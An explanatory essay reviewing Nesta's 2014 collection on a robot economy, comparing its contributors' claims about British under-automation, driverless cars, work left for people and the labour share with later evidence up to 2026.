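# "Our Work Here Is Done: Visions of a Robot Economy", Nesta's 2014 essay collection edited by Stian Westlake

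## What did the collection argue, and was it right about Britain?

*Our Work Here Is Done: Visions of a Robot Economy* collects thirteen short essays on how robots affect work, pay and ownership. Nesta, a British charity that funds and studies innovation, published it for free in June 2014, during London Tech Week. Stian Westlake, then Nesta's executive director of policy and research, edited the book and wrote its introduction.

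Most of the contributors were journalists, bloggers and academics writing for general readers. Part 1, on economics, has essays by Ryan Avent of *The Economist*, Noah Smith, who taught at Stony Brook and wrote the blog Noahpinion, and the finance blogger Frances Coppola. Two roboticists, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Nick Hawes of the University of Birmingham, wrote Part 2, on what machines might soon do. In Part 3, the historian E. R. Truitt covers medieval automata and the science writer Jon Turney covers robots in fiction. Part 4, "Robots and Justice", takes up nearly half the book. In it, Izabella Kaminska of the *Financial Times* writes about Silicon Valley, Georgina Voss about women's work, the philosopher Edward Skidelsky about why machines are not slaves, and Frederick Guy of Birkbeck about bargaining power. Tess Reidy of *The Guardian* interviewed workers for her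 essay, and Steve Randy Waldman of the blog Interfluidity writes about why people keep their value.

The contributors did not share a single argument. Westlake's claim about Britain set the book apart from other writing on robots. At the launch, Nesta summed it up as "not too many robots, but too few".

### The debate the book joined

By 2014 the fear that machines would take people's jobs had become front-page news. Westlake printed a count of English-language news headlines containing the word "robot", which rose from under 2,000 in 1999 to over 14,000 in 2013. Foxconn, which assembles Apple's products, had announced plans for a million robots in its Chinese factories. Amazon had bought a maker of warehouse robots, and Google had bought Boston Dynamics, whose walking robots were famous on YouTube.

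The economics behind the fear was about a decade old. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane observed that computers were more likely to take over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules (bookkeeping, operating a lathe), than non-routine ones (nursing, investment banking). Routine jobs tended to pay middling wages, so computers reduced their number and left what the economist Alan Manning called "lovely jobs" and "lousy jobs" at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee then popularised a more alarming version in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014), arguing that computers were starting to take over non-routine work too.

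In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced a widely quoted estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using nine features from official job descriptions, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. They counted anything above 70 per cent as high risk, and these occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers. The British figure is quoted as either 35 or 36 per cent.

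Frey and Osborne's percentage rests on a few dozen expert guesses about what machines could do, which a model then extended to other occupations. It is not a forecast of what employers will do, and the RSA, a London society that researches social policy, noted in 2017 that Frey and Osborne had insisted on this themselves. Other estimates for Britain ranged from 10 per cent (the OECD) to 30 per cent (the accountants PwC). The OECD's estimate is so much lower mainly because its researchers looked at the tasks individual workers do, and most jobs in occupations rated as high-risk include some tasks that are hard to automate.

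A decade on, the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank on living standards, compared the estimate with what had happened. Britain's employment rate rose every year from 2013 until the pandemic, peaking at 76.3 per cent. Between 2013 and 2019, the number of car washers, supposedly among the most automatable workers, grew by 38 per cent, and the number of kitchen assistants grew by 18 per cent. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse of work, but weaker evidence about the rest of the twenty-year period, because it stops before language models could do office work. The foundation's researchers thought it was too early to judge AI. They also found that over forty years, employment in the jobs most exposed to robots fell by about half, while employment in the least exposed jobs grew by a similar proportion.

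### The Robot Hypothesis and its sceptics

Westlake called the popular fear the Robot Hypothesis. It holds that robots are learning to do human work, and that this destroys jobs and makes the rich richer and the poor poorer. He used "robot" loosely, to include self-service checkouts and even translation software. The hypothesis combines a claim about jobs with a claim about inequality, and one can be true without the other. Autor's finding, for instance, supports the claim about inequality but doesn't imply that the total number of jobs will fall.

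Westlake set out three objections to the hypothesis. The first is that new jobs appear. When tractors displaced farm labourers, their sons went to work in factories, and when factories needed fewer hands, the next generation went into services. Some who hold this view, such as the commentator Tim Worstall, welcome automation outright, since people work in order to live. The second is that automation is the wrong explanation for inequality. The American economist Dean Baker attributes inequality to "the rich writing the rules to make themselves richer" through lower taxes, weaker unions and less protection for workers, and Thomas Piketty stresses the enormous pay of "supermanagers". The third is that people have feared the end of work before, and it never came. Geoff Mulgan, then Nesta's chief executive, had pointed to the Luddites in the 1810s, Wassily Leontief in the 1970s and Jeremy Rifkin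 in the 1990s.

Westlake replied to Baker and Piketty that social causes do not rule out technical ones. Borrowing an example from Guy's essay, he noted that a computerised till lets a manager monitor a cashier closely, and a Bloomberg terminal helps sustain the financial markets that pay the cashier's chief executive in share options. He replied to Mulgan that past exaggerated predictions do not show that the next one is wrong. He thought information technology resembled steam and electricity, which had transformed whole economies.

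These replies show that the Robot Hypothesis could still be true, but they give little evidence that it is. Westlake also never really answers the first objection. He complains that the enthusiasts give little thought to how the new jobs will arrive, then proposes policies to help them arrive, which concedes much of that objection. His position is best read as a case for insurance, since large losses are possible and a government can prepare for them without being sure they will happen.

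That position depends on his view that "technology is not destiny". He drew on Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, who argues that a major technology changes a society mainly through a new "techno-economic paradigm", the set of principles, rules and institutions that people build around it. Electricity is the standard example. An electric motor did little for a factory designed around one central steam engine. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. At home, electric appliances saved labour, but their effect on women's lives also depended on law and custom. Westlake cited Truitt's essay in support, since medieval writers debated what artificial servants would mean for society centuries before anyone could build one.

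Avent's essay is in some tension with this view. He writes that great inventions "warp society like a powerful gravitational field", and his main example is the car, around which Americans rebuilt their cities, shops and habits. He thinks great technical change almost inevitably brings great social change. The two views are compatible if the upheaval is unavoidable but its direction is open. The RSA quotes Frey taking a similar position, that any loss of equality would be a failure of policy.

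### Too few robots

Britain's recovery from the 2008 financial crisis was peculiar. Employment came back quickly, but median wages fell much further than in the United States, and productivity had barely grown by 2014. Westlake's explanation for all three was that British firms had met rising demand by hiring cheap workers, where firms elsewhere would have bought machines. He credited the argument to Avent, though it does not appear in Avent's essay for the book. In *The new machine age*, an article for the newspaper City AM, Westlake added figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, showing that American manufacturers had twice as many robots as British ones, and German manufacturers more than three times as many.

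Low wages can discourage firms from buying machines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a packing machine costs £60,000, lasts five years and needs £3,000 a year in upkeep. The purchase price works out at £12,000 a year, so the machine costs £15,000 a year in total. A firm that pays a worker £18,000 a year to do the same packing saves £3,000 a year by buying the machine. A firm that pays £14,000 would lose £1,000 a year by buying it, so it keeps the worker.

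Each firm behaves sensibly, and more people have jobs than would otherwise. But a worker packing by hand produces no more next year than this year, so the firm has no extra output to pay for a higher wage, and a machine remains too expensive to replace the worker at the old wage. Meanwhile, foreign rivals get better machines and their costs fall. Westlake called this low-wage, low-productivity trap "a way of avoiding a robot dystopia, but a very unsatisfactory one".

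He also blamed short-sighted managers and investors. In the same example, the machine saves £15,000 a year after upkeep at a wage of £18,000, so the firm recovers its £60,000 in four years. A manager who insists on recovering the money in three years will turn down a profitable machine.

Westlake therefore wanted better corporate governance and more "patient capital", money from investors who can wait years for a return. If private investors would not supply it, a public lender modelled on Germany's development bank KfW might. In City AM he also proposed tax relief for investment, citing Singapore, which extended its research tax credit to firms that install innovative machinery. He wanted regulators to run trials of technologies such as AI medical diagnosis and automated fraud detection, in limited areas or for limited periods.

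The other half of his programme concerned the work that would be left for people. He proposed industrial strategies for social care and the creative industries, covering skills, finance, research and public procurement. The government already had such strategies for manufacturing sectors but not for these two. He also wanted schools to teach children to make things with digital technology and to help them develop resilience and social skills. He recognised a weakness in his plan for social care, which is that the state pays for much of it. He asked how the state could create well-paid care jobs when public money was short, but gave no answer. His ideas for spreading the ownership of robots belong with the other authors' proposals on sharing the gains.

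### British factories since 2014

Westlake was right at least that Britain was under-automated, and it still is. The usual measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. *Mapping the Innovation and Commercialisation Infrastructure for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Salihu, Jibril and colleagues, 2026) puts Britain's at 111 in 2023, against a world average of 162. The manufacturers' association Make UK ranked the country 24th in the world in *Making it Smarter* (2025).

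In November 2026 the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas reported newer IFR densities for Britain's competitors, in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*. In 2025 they were 469 in Germany, 323 in the United States and 240 in the European Union. (The IFR now gives a world average of 152 and calls it a record, so it must have recalculated earlier years.) If British density has grown since 2023 at the European Union's recent pace of about 35 per cent in five years, it was roughly 125 in 2025, which is 39 per cent of the American level and 27 per cent of the German. On that estimate, Britain has fallen further behind the United States since 2014, when Westlake put it at half the American level, but its position relative to Germany seems to have changed little.

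British factories installed 2,500 robots in 2024, compared with almost 27,000 in Germany and 5,100 in Spain, according to the IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). British purchases were roughly flat over the decade, apart from a record 3,800 in 2023. The IFR attributes that record to the "super-deduction", a temporary tax break that let companies deduct more than the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits. Firms evidently respond to tax relief, as Westlake expected. But installations fell by 35 per cent the year after, and some of the firms that bought in 2023 had probably brought their orders forward. Demand also fell elsewhere in Europe in 2025, by 8 per cent in Germany and 15 per cent in Spain, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

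It is much less clear whether low wages are the reason. The car washers support Westlake's argument. The Resolution Foundation cites them against Frey and Osborne, but car-washing machines had existed for decades, and one would expect hand washing to boom where labour is cheap. The evidence from the minimum wage counts against him. The adult rate rose from £6.50 an hour in late 2014 to £12.21 in April 2025, far faster than prices, yet robot purchases stayed flat. This test is imperfect because many factory workers earn well above the minimum. Manufacturers pay 8 per cent more than the average for the whole economy, according to Make UK's *Executive Survey 2026* (2026). Still, if cheap labour were the main obstacle, one would expect robot purchases to have risen at least a little.

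Engineers tend to give other reasons. In *The UK is good at building robots*, an article published by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) in November 2026, Mike Wilson of the Manufacturing Technology Centre says that 95 per cent of British manufacturing businesses are small or medium-sized. British factories also tend to make small numbers of high-value products, according to the article. In the invented example, a firm that has only enough packing to use the machine half the time would replace half a worker. At £18,000 a year that saves £9,000, and the machine still costs close to £15,000. The firm would be right to refuse the machine even if it paid well above the British average for packers, and patient capital would not change that. Wilson also says that British firms take pride in keeping old machines running, while German firms take pride in buying new ones.

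It is unclear how much Britain's shortage of robots has held back its productivity. The Resolution Foundation found that between 1995 and 2019 an industry with one more robot per thousand workers had productivity growth about 3 per cent faster. But this is a correlation across industries, and carmakers, who use the most robots, differ from metal producers in many other ways. In 1993 Spain and Britain each had about 0.3 robots per thousand workers. By 2019 Spain had 3.07 and Britain 0.66, yet Spain's productivity growth over the period was weak. Britain's productivity problem has persisted. Output per hour worked was 0.8 per cent lower in the second quarter of 2025 than a year before, according to Industrial News' *Overcoming the UK's SME automation barrier*. A single year's change proves little, but it is not the recovery Westlake hoped for.

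Governments have slowly taken up parts of his programme. The research funder UKRI is running a £52 million *Robotics adoption programme* from April 2026 to March 2030, built around regional hubs that help firms try out robots. That sum would buy fewer than 900 of the invented packing machines. Wilson welcomes the hubs but told IMechE that only about half have a manufacturing focus and that the West Midlands, a major industrial region, has none. In *Red tape to be slashed for British robotics and defence innovators*, the UK government made robotics a priority for an office it launched in 2024 to remove outdated rules. This resembles Westlake's test-beds, but with less emphasis on experiment and more on removing rules.

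### An economy of services

A more basic objection is that robot density doesn't measure whether a bank has automated its paperwork or a hospital its appointments. Manufacturing makes up 10 per cent of Britain's GDP and provides 2.6 million jobs, according to Make UK. At 111 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, Britain has fewer than 30,000 robots. Even if that number doubled, most workers would never encounter one.

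From Arse to Elbow, a British politics blog, made a related complaint in an early review, *The Golden Age* (2014). It called the essays "little more than souped-up blog posts" and advertisements for other books, with well-worn remarks on jobs and inequality. It also found the contributors "largely reluctant to address issues of class and property", except for Kaminska and Waldman, who at least touched on politics. The criticism of the book's originality is fair, but the charge about property is too harsh, because several authors discuss who should own the machines. The review's most useful criticism is that people who believe in long technological waves, as Perez does, fixate on hardware such as robot cars and underestimate software, which programmers can copy and reuse far more cheaply than anyone can reuse machine parts.

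Westlake's thesis can hold despite the objection if British firms outside manufacturing were also slow to invest, and there is some evidence that they were. In 2017 the RSA, which also argued that Britain had too few robots, reported that business spending on computing, machinery and other equipment had barely risen in real terms since 2000. It found that most sectors had a poor record, with finance the clear exception. Only a small fraction of business leaders were investing in AI or robotics or planned to do so soon, and most of the others thought the technology too expensive or unproven. These findings support Westlake better than any count of factory robots, though they are nine years old and predate the AI systems that offices now use.

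Westlake later turned from machines to intangible capital, which includes software, designs, brands, training and ways of organising a business. He wrote two books about it with the economist Jonathan Haskel, *Capitalism without Capital* (2017) and *Restarting the Future* (2022). A firm can use the same software in ten branches or a thousand at little extra cost, which it can't do with a packing machine. Intangible assets are worth more in combination, so firms that already own many gain most from adding more. Leading firms get further ahead, and the rest have less reason to invest. Rivals can also copy ideas, which reduces the return to whoever paid for them. Haskel and Westlake argue that growth in intangible investment slowed after the financial crisis and that this helps explain weak productivity growth across rich countries, including Britain.

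On this account cheap labour matters less than it did in 2014, since paying packers low wages gives a firm no obvious reason to skimp on software or training. But the case for patient capital is stronger. If a borrower fails, a bank can seize and sell a lathe it lent against, but not a half-finished reorganisation or a training course, so firms that depend on such things need shareholders who are willing to wait.

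## What did the authors expect machines to do, and what can machines do now?

Nick Hawes's essay in Westlake's collection explains why factories are the easiest places to put robots. Hawes defines a robot as a machine that "automates a physical task". An industrial robot repeats fixed movements with sub-millimetre precision. It doesn't need to sense its surroundings because engineers have put every part in a known position and timed every conveyor belt to match. Nobody can organise a high street or a hospital corridor that way, so a robot that works there must be autonomous, meaning that it uses information about its surroundings to control its own actions.

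### A robot at the kerb

Hawes's example is a wheeled robot that has to cross a road. The factory solution would be a level crossing, which keeps the road clear at known times. Without one, the robot must sense the traffic, decide when to go, and drive to the other kerb while keeping track of its position. The driving is ordinary engineering. Deciding when to go would also be easy if the robot had every vehicle's position and speed, because computers are good at calculating whether a gap is long enough.

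A driverless car's lasers and cameras supply only distances and patterns of light, from which its software must infer what is on the road. Vehicles can also hide one another, so what looks like one car may be two, and a slow lorry can mask a fast motorbike. Roboticists therefore program the car to consider several interpretations and assign each a probability. In Hawes's example, a laser reading has a 0.6 probability of coming from one car, 0.3 from two cars, and 0.1 from a lorry and a motorbike.

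Some invented numbers show why this makes the decision harder. Suppose that crossing now would be safe 99 per cent of the time if there is one car, 90 per cent if there are two, and 30 per cent if there is a motorbike behind a lorry. Weighted by the probability of each interpretation, the overall chance of a safe crossing is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 89 per cent. A robot that relied on the most likely interpretation would predict one crash in a hundred such crossings, but would have more than ten. To bring the risk from motorbikes alone below one in a thousand, it would have to keep looking until the probability of a hidden one fell from one in ten to about one in 700.

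Meanwhile the traffic keeps moving, so the robot also has to predict what drivers will do next, perhaps including how they will react to a robot waiting at the kerb. If it predicts badly, it will either fail to cross or be hit by a vehicle.

Hawes concluded that "variation is the enemy of autonomy". A robot that crosses only cul-de-sacs on housing estates is much easier to build than one that must also manage high streets and winding country lanes. He therefore expected single-purpose machines, and thought a robot with a range of skills was a very long way off. In 2014 shoppers could buy one robot to cut the lawn and another to sweep the floor, but none that did both. He expected the first customers to be firms that needed the same task done on a large scale, such as fast-food chains with many floors to clean. A humanoid body could physically do many jobs, but it would still need software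 for each one.

Hawes also criticised his own field. Planning researchers typically assumed that nothing would change while the machine was making its plan, and mapping researchers had long assumed that buildings stay the same from day to day. Components built on such assumptions can fail inside a real robot, so he wanted researchers to spend more time on complete systems.

### Winfield's forecasts

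Winfield thought a "second wave" of robots was arriving that would work alongside people instead of behind safety cages. He warned that prediction was more or less impossible, then picked out four developments.

He expected wearable robots to move from the laboratory into real use within five to ten years. He imagined a strap-on "leg-chair" that would let a wheelchair user stand, walk and run for the bus. His own laboratory had built a plastic hand exoskeleton that senses a stroke patient's finger movements and adds a little power to them. He also wanted to revive remotely operated robots by replacing their operators' low-resolution screens with virtual reality headsets, so that the robot's camera would turn with the operator's head. Soft robots, made of flexible materials, were at an earlier stage. They appealed to him because they would be safer, since a soft, light robot that fell on someone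 would do no more damage than a falling child. The fourth technology he discussed was the driverless car.

Winfield deliberately left out machine intelligence. He thought human-level AI would take much longer than the few decades some people predicted, because nobody understood what intelligence is or how brains produce it. He also thought robotics could do without it. For example, passengers need to trust a driverless car, but it doesn't have to be able to debate philosophy. He thought optimists, who expected superintelligent machines to solve the world's problems, and pessimists, who expected them to threaten humanity's existence, were "equally wrong" about when such machines would arrive and what would happen afterwards.

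His argument about timing was weak. Engineers can build things that nobody fully understands, and developers have since built language models that write, program and hold conversations, even though nobody has settled what intelligence is. Human-level AI within a few decades of 2014 now looks much more plausible than he allowed. He gave no argument for what he said would happen afterwards, and nobody can check it yet.

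### Driverless cars

Winfield's prediction about driverless cars is the best test of his foresight because he gave a timeframe and a specific example. He saw "no significant technical reason" why, in five to ten years (between 2019 and 2024), an elderly woman without a driving licence couldn't have a small car take her to the shops and then to a friend's house for tea.

He believed that the technology for driverless cars already existed. Nearly twenty years earlier, a university team in Munich had demonstrated a Mercedes that drove to Denmark with a human intervening only about 5 per cent of the time. In a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, driverless cars had coped fairly well with cluttered streets. He thought the remaining problems were legislation, insurance and getting people used to the idea. In 2014, the driver of an expensive Mercedes could already let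 it steer on the motorway, but by law had to keep watching the road and was responsible for any accident.

He underestimated the 5 per cent of driving that the Munich figure leaves to a human. On a twenty-minute trip to the shops, that is one minute, and a passenger who can't drive can't take over. Eliminating that minute was still a hard engineering problem, because the situations a car can't handle are likely to be the rare and varied ones that worried Hawes.

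Even so, the technical forecast was roughly right. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Such taxis now operate in several cities in the United States and China, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more* (2026). The elderly woman could make her trip in one of those cities, but in a taxi rather than her own car.

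She could not make it in Britain. The government had promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026, but the service that Uber and the British company Wayve launched on 3 September had a driver in every front seat. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, counted 12 of these cars on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. The cars needed drivers because Transport for London (TfL) had licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). A human must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible, much like the Mercedes owner of 2014. A separate permit scheme for cars without drivers had opened on 15 May, but by early September no operator had completed even the first stage in London.

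Much of what the law requires is proof that the engineering works, so the legal obstacle Winfield described is partly an engineering one. To join the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a company must show that its system can do all the driving without anyone monitoring it, and that it is at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Staff in a remote control room may only advise the system. The remaining provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are due to take effect in late 2027.

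*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by the London Assembly's transport committee, also raises doubts about how well the cars cope with London. Witnesses described vehicles that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, as Hawes predicted a robot with a poor model of traffic would. Operators base their safety claims on results from American cities, and the committee was not convinced that these would carry over to London's more complex roads.

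The committee also pointed out that the cars on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and that without a driver there would be nobody to help an older passenger get in. Winfield's scene leaves this problem out. Taxi drivers also help frail people across wet pavements, which may be harder to automate than driving.

### What an invention does to everything else

Avent judged an invention by how far society rearranges itself around it, so he was less interested in whether a car can drive itself. The economist Robert Gordon had dismissed driverless cars, arguing that once people are inside a car, it makes little difference who drives. Avent agreed that the car itself would perform much the same, but thought this was the wrong comparison.

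Avent's first example is the kitchen. Pessimists take the similarity between 1960s and modern kitchens as a sign that innovation has slowed, but Avent replied that kitchen appliances had their largest effect outside the kitchen. The share of married American women with paid jobs rose from 25 per cent in 1950 to 60 per cent in 2000, and by one estimate appliances account for nearly half of the increase. Similarly, the Model T Ford could travel 170 miles, but this was of little use until there were roads and places to buy fuel.

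He thought that driverless cars might bring changes on this scale. Cities could do without traffic signals and build narrower roads. Delivery vehicles could travel empty to collect goods, and combined with 3D printing they might make warehouses obsolete. He predicted that driverless cars could "eliminate traffic", but he also pointed out that people do more of anything that becomes cheaper or easier, and that these cars could make journeys with nobody inside. More journeys mean more traffic, which worried the London committee.

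Almost nothing has happened in London yet by Avent's standard, since the Uber and Wayve cars were fewer than three in every 10,000 on the app. But he set no deadline, and the ordinary car took a century to have its full effect. A slow start therefore does not refute him, and it is hard to say what evidence would.

He also predicted that technical upheaval would produce alienation and new political movements, and there are early signs of this. IWGB's *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), a trade union petition, asks London's mayor to stop the cars to protect the city's 100,000 private hire drivers. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners in June, 42 per cent opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29 per cent supported them, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The mayor has raised the possibility of limiting the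 number of driverless cars. Avent thought that unfriendly institutions wouldn't endanger the future of such cars. A cap would still allow them on the road but would limit how far London was reorganised around them. That fits Westlake's view of technology better than Avent's.

### Software went first

The book's contributors mostly pictured machines that move about, but the fastest progress since then has been in software that writes, makes images and programs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially managed 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude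 Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system's work is still worse than a professional's on more than half the projects, but the success rate has risen sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Robots have improved as well. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) described a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That is impressive, but a person would still have to step in often if one attempt in 25 failed. A production line is also the kind of orderly setting where Hawes expected robots to do well.

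In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Operating in a simulation is easier than in a real hospital corridor, and a robot that fails four times in ten is not much use. But Hawes assumed that a humanoid would need separate software for each task, and here one model that wasn't built specially for robots attempted all ten. The result also counts against Winfield, who called it a myth that robotics was waiting for a breakthrough in AI. General-purpose robots apparently did need one, though special-purpose robots may not have.

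Hawes's road-crossing example helps explain why software advanced before robots, though he didn't predict that it would. A road may have a motorbike hidden from view, but a program can read a whole document, which doesn't change while the program decides what to do. Mistakes in a document can also be undone, unlike a robot's mistake halfway across a road. Nicola Jennings, a newspaper cartoonist whom Tess Reidy interviewed for the book, liked drawing on a computer because it was "so fabulous to be able to undo".

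### What would be left for people

Several contributors thought that some work would, or should, remain human. They had different reasons, and it takes different evidence to test them.

Some believed that machines could not do certain things. At the book's launch, Coppola said in *Robots and the future of work* that one thing robots cannot do is "understanding and responding to human needs and wants". In the book, she wrote only that people were much better than machines at handling the unexpected. Jennings told Reidy that software could distort any photograph, but that only a caricaturist knows which feature to exaggerate to bring out someone's character, and that no computer would ever achieve that human touch.

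A single machine that does the task is enough to refute a claim of this kind, and there is already evidence against Coppola's. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked people to rate written replies to someone describing a personal experience. The raters found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies the AI had written. However, they were judging replies to other people, and a short written reply is a small part of caring for someone.

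Coppola could also say that she meant something deeper by understanding. Replying to a reader's comment on her speech, she wrote that a really effective robot companion would probably have to be sentient, and ratings of its replies can't show whether it is. But conversation has so far proved much easier to automate than the physical side of care, the opposite of what she expected. She thought robots could take over the physical work and leave the conversation to people. A robot, she said, would give "a perfectly good haircut" but not the chat that goes with it.

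The book also makes claims about what customers want. Reidy concluded that "customers are choosing the checkout worker over the self-service till", citing a survey in which 60 per cent of people preferred staffed tills. But 84 per cent of respondents had needed help with a self-service till, and more than 40 per cent had met technical problems, so some may only have disliked bad machines. Leanne Appleyard, a supermarket checkout assistant whom Reidy interviewed, also contradicts her. She said that she had to wave at customers to show she was free, because they were going to the self-service tills. Reidy has better support from the doctor's surgery where Sue Mustoe is a secretary. Many patients there still chose to speak to staff when they could have checked in on a screen.

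Coppola made a narrower prediction, that machines would serve the mass market while some customers paid extra for a human. At least for emotional support, people do seem to value the human source itself. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People rated the replies as more empathic when they believed a human had written them, and they tended to choose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. This is compatible with the crisis-line result, because people can prefer an AI's reply despite its label and still rate it lower than they would if they thought a human had written it. Neither result shows how many people would pay more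 for a human.

Edward Skidelsky argued that machines can replace only some kinds of human service without loss. His argument holds even if machines can do everything and customers are content. He was replying to Oscar Wilde, who hoped in 1891 that machines would be the slaves of the future and do all the "ugly, horrible, uninteresting work". Skidelsky borrowed Aristotle's distinction between poesis, action for the sake of a separate result, and praxis, action that is its own end. Cleaning is poesis, so if the house is clean, nobody feels cheated to learn that a robot did it. Cooking for friends is praxis, so a delicious dinner means less to the guests once they find out that it came from Waitrose.

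Skidelsky counted teaching, medicine and nursing as praxis too. He argued that a surgeon who made someone understand calculus by adjusting their brain would not have taught them calculus, because teaching works through explanations and examples. But he wrote that he saw no barriers in principle to mechanising education, medicine or art, and he expected it to happen. A better AI doctor would therefore confirm his forecast without answering his objection.

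Skidelsky thought the economist William Baumol had missed this possibility. Baumol argued that live services would become ever more expensive relative to manufactured goods, because a 45-minute Schubert quartet still takes four musicians three hours of labour. Skidelsky replied that businesses had found ways to mechanise services. Banks first reduced their managers to passing on a computer's decisions about loans, and then largely did without them. Audiences moved from classical music to pop that technicians make mostly on computers.

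Medicine is the hardest case for Skidelsky. A patient with a dangerous infection mainly wants to be cured, and would be sensible to choose an accurate machine over a kind but less accurate doctor. Skidelsky could accept this and say the patient still gives up something of value. But then the decision depends on how much the doctor's kindness is worth compared with the cure, and the distinction between poesis and praxis doesn't help to weigh them.

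Evidence that people are happy with machine-made art would not persuade him either, since he regards the change in taste as part of the damage. He therefore needs a reason other than people's feelings to think that a contented listener has lost anything. His best one comes from an imaginary recording that a computer makes in the style of the pianist Vladimir Horowitz after Horowitz's death. He quotes the philosopher Denis Dutton, who held that listeners to piano music assume that "one person's ten unaided fingers" are producing the sound. Someone who loves the fake recording has lost something, even if she never finds out, because she admires a feat that nobody performed.

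## How do the essays explain automation's effect on pay?

Machines can lower people's pay without taking their jobs. Four essays in the collection, by Noah Smith, Frances Coppola, Frederick Guy and Georgina Voss, explain how. Their explanations could all be right, but they predict different things.

### The workers' share

Smith starts from the fact that most people are born able to work, learn and earn, so no one person can end up with everything. For most of modern history, about two-thirds of income in most rich countries went to workers and the other third went to the owners of capital as dividends, interest, rent and capital gains. Smith wrote that the workers' share, called the labour share, had fallen by several percentage points since 2000, to around 60 per cent or lower.

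A fall of that size can cancel out workers' gains from economic growth. Suppose output rises from 100 to 110 while the labour share falls from 67 to 60 per cent. Workers' total income falls from 67 to 66, while owners' income rises by a third, from 33 to 44. Output would have to grow by almost 12 per cent to keep workers' total income at 67.

Smith thought the computer was the most likely cause. A machine saw makes its user more productive, but a computer can replace a worker by doing some of the thinking. Economists call this capital-biased technological change, meaning technical progress that raises the owners' share of income at workers' expense. In Smith's extreme case, a $5 robot does everything you do, only better, and you become "as obsolete as a horse". He didn't expect things to go that far, because people, unlike horses, can own property and sign contracts.

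He also offered a rival explanation for the fall in labour's share of income. China's entry into world trade had roughly doubled the number of workers available to multinational companies. With so many more workers for the same amount of capital, wages fall and capital earns more. If this explanation is right, the labour share should eventually recover as China builds up its own capital.

It has fallen further instead. The American share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The series begins in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*), and the share stayed between roughly 60 and 65 per cent until early this century (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). On another measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter,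 which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*).

China alone therefore looks like a poor explanation, but machines may not be to blame, since growing market power among large companies would also raise profits at workers' expense. Recent AI can't have caused most of the fall either. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, points out that the share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom. He expects AI to speed up the decline in a way that Smith did not consider. Data centres absorb huge sums but employ few people, and they are drawing investment away from housing and factories, which employ many more. Krugman therefore expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

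The labour share has fallen more slowly than in the example. American output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The labour share would have to fall by about 1.1 percentage points in a year to cancel the effect of that rise on average pay. Since early this century it has fallen by about half a point a year at most. Average pay can still rise when the share falls that slowly, though it rises more slowly than output.

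### A ceiling on wages

Coppola explains why pay might become more unequal among workers. She looks at Westlake's comparison of wages and machine costs from the worker's point of view, where the cost of a machine limits the pay of anyone it could replace.

If the annual cost of owning and running the hypothetical packing machine in Westlake's argument fell from £15,000 to £12,000, a packer would have to accept £12,000 or lose the job. If the legal minimum came to £14,000, the packer couldn't accept that wage, and the firm would buy the machine. A minimum wage above the machine's cost therefore causes unemployment instead of low pay. Without a minimum, Coppola thought, low-skilled wages could eventually fall to starvation levels.

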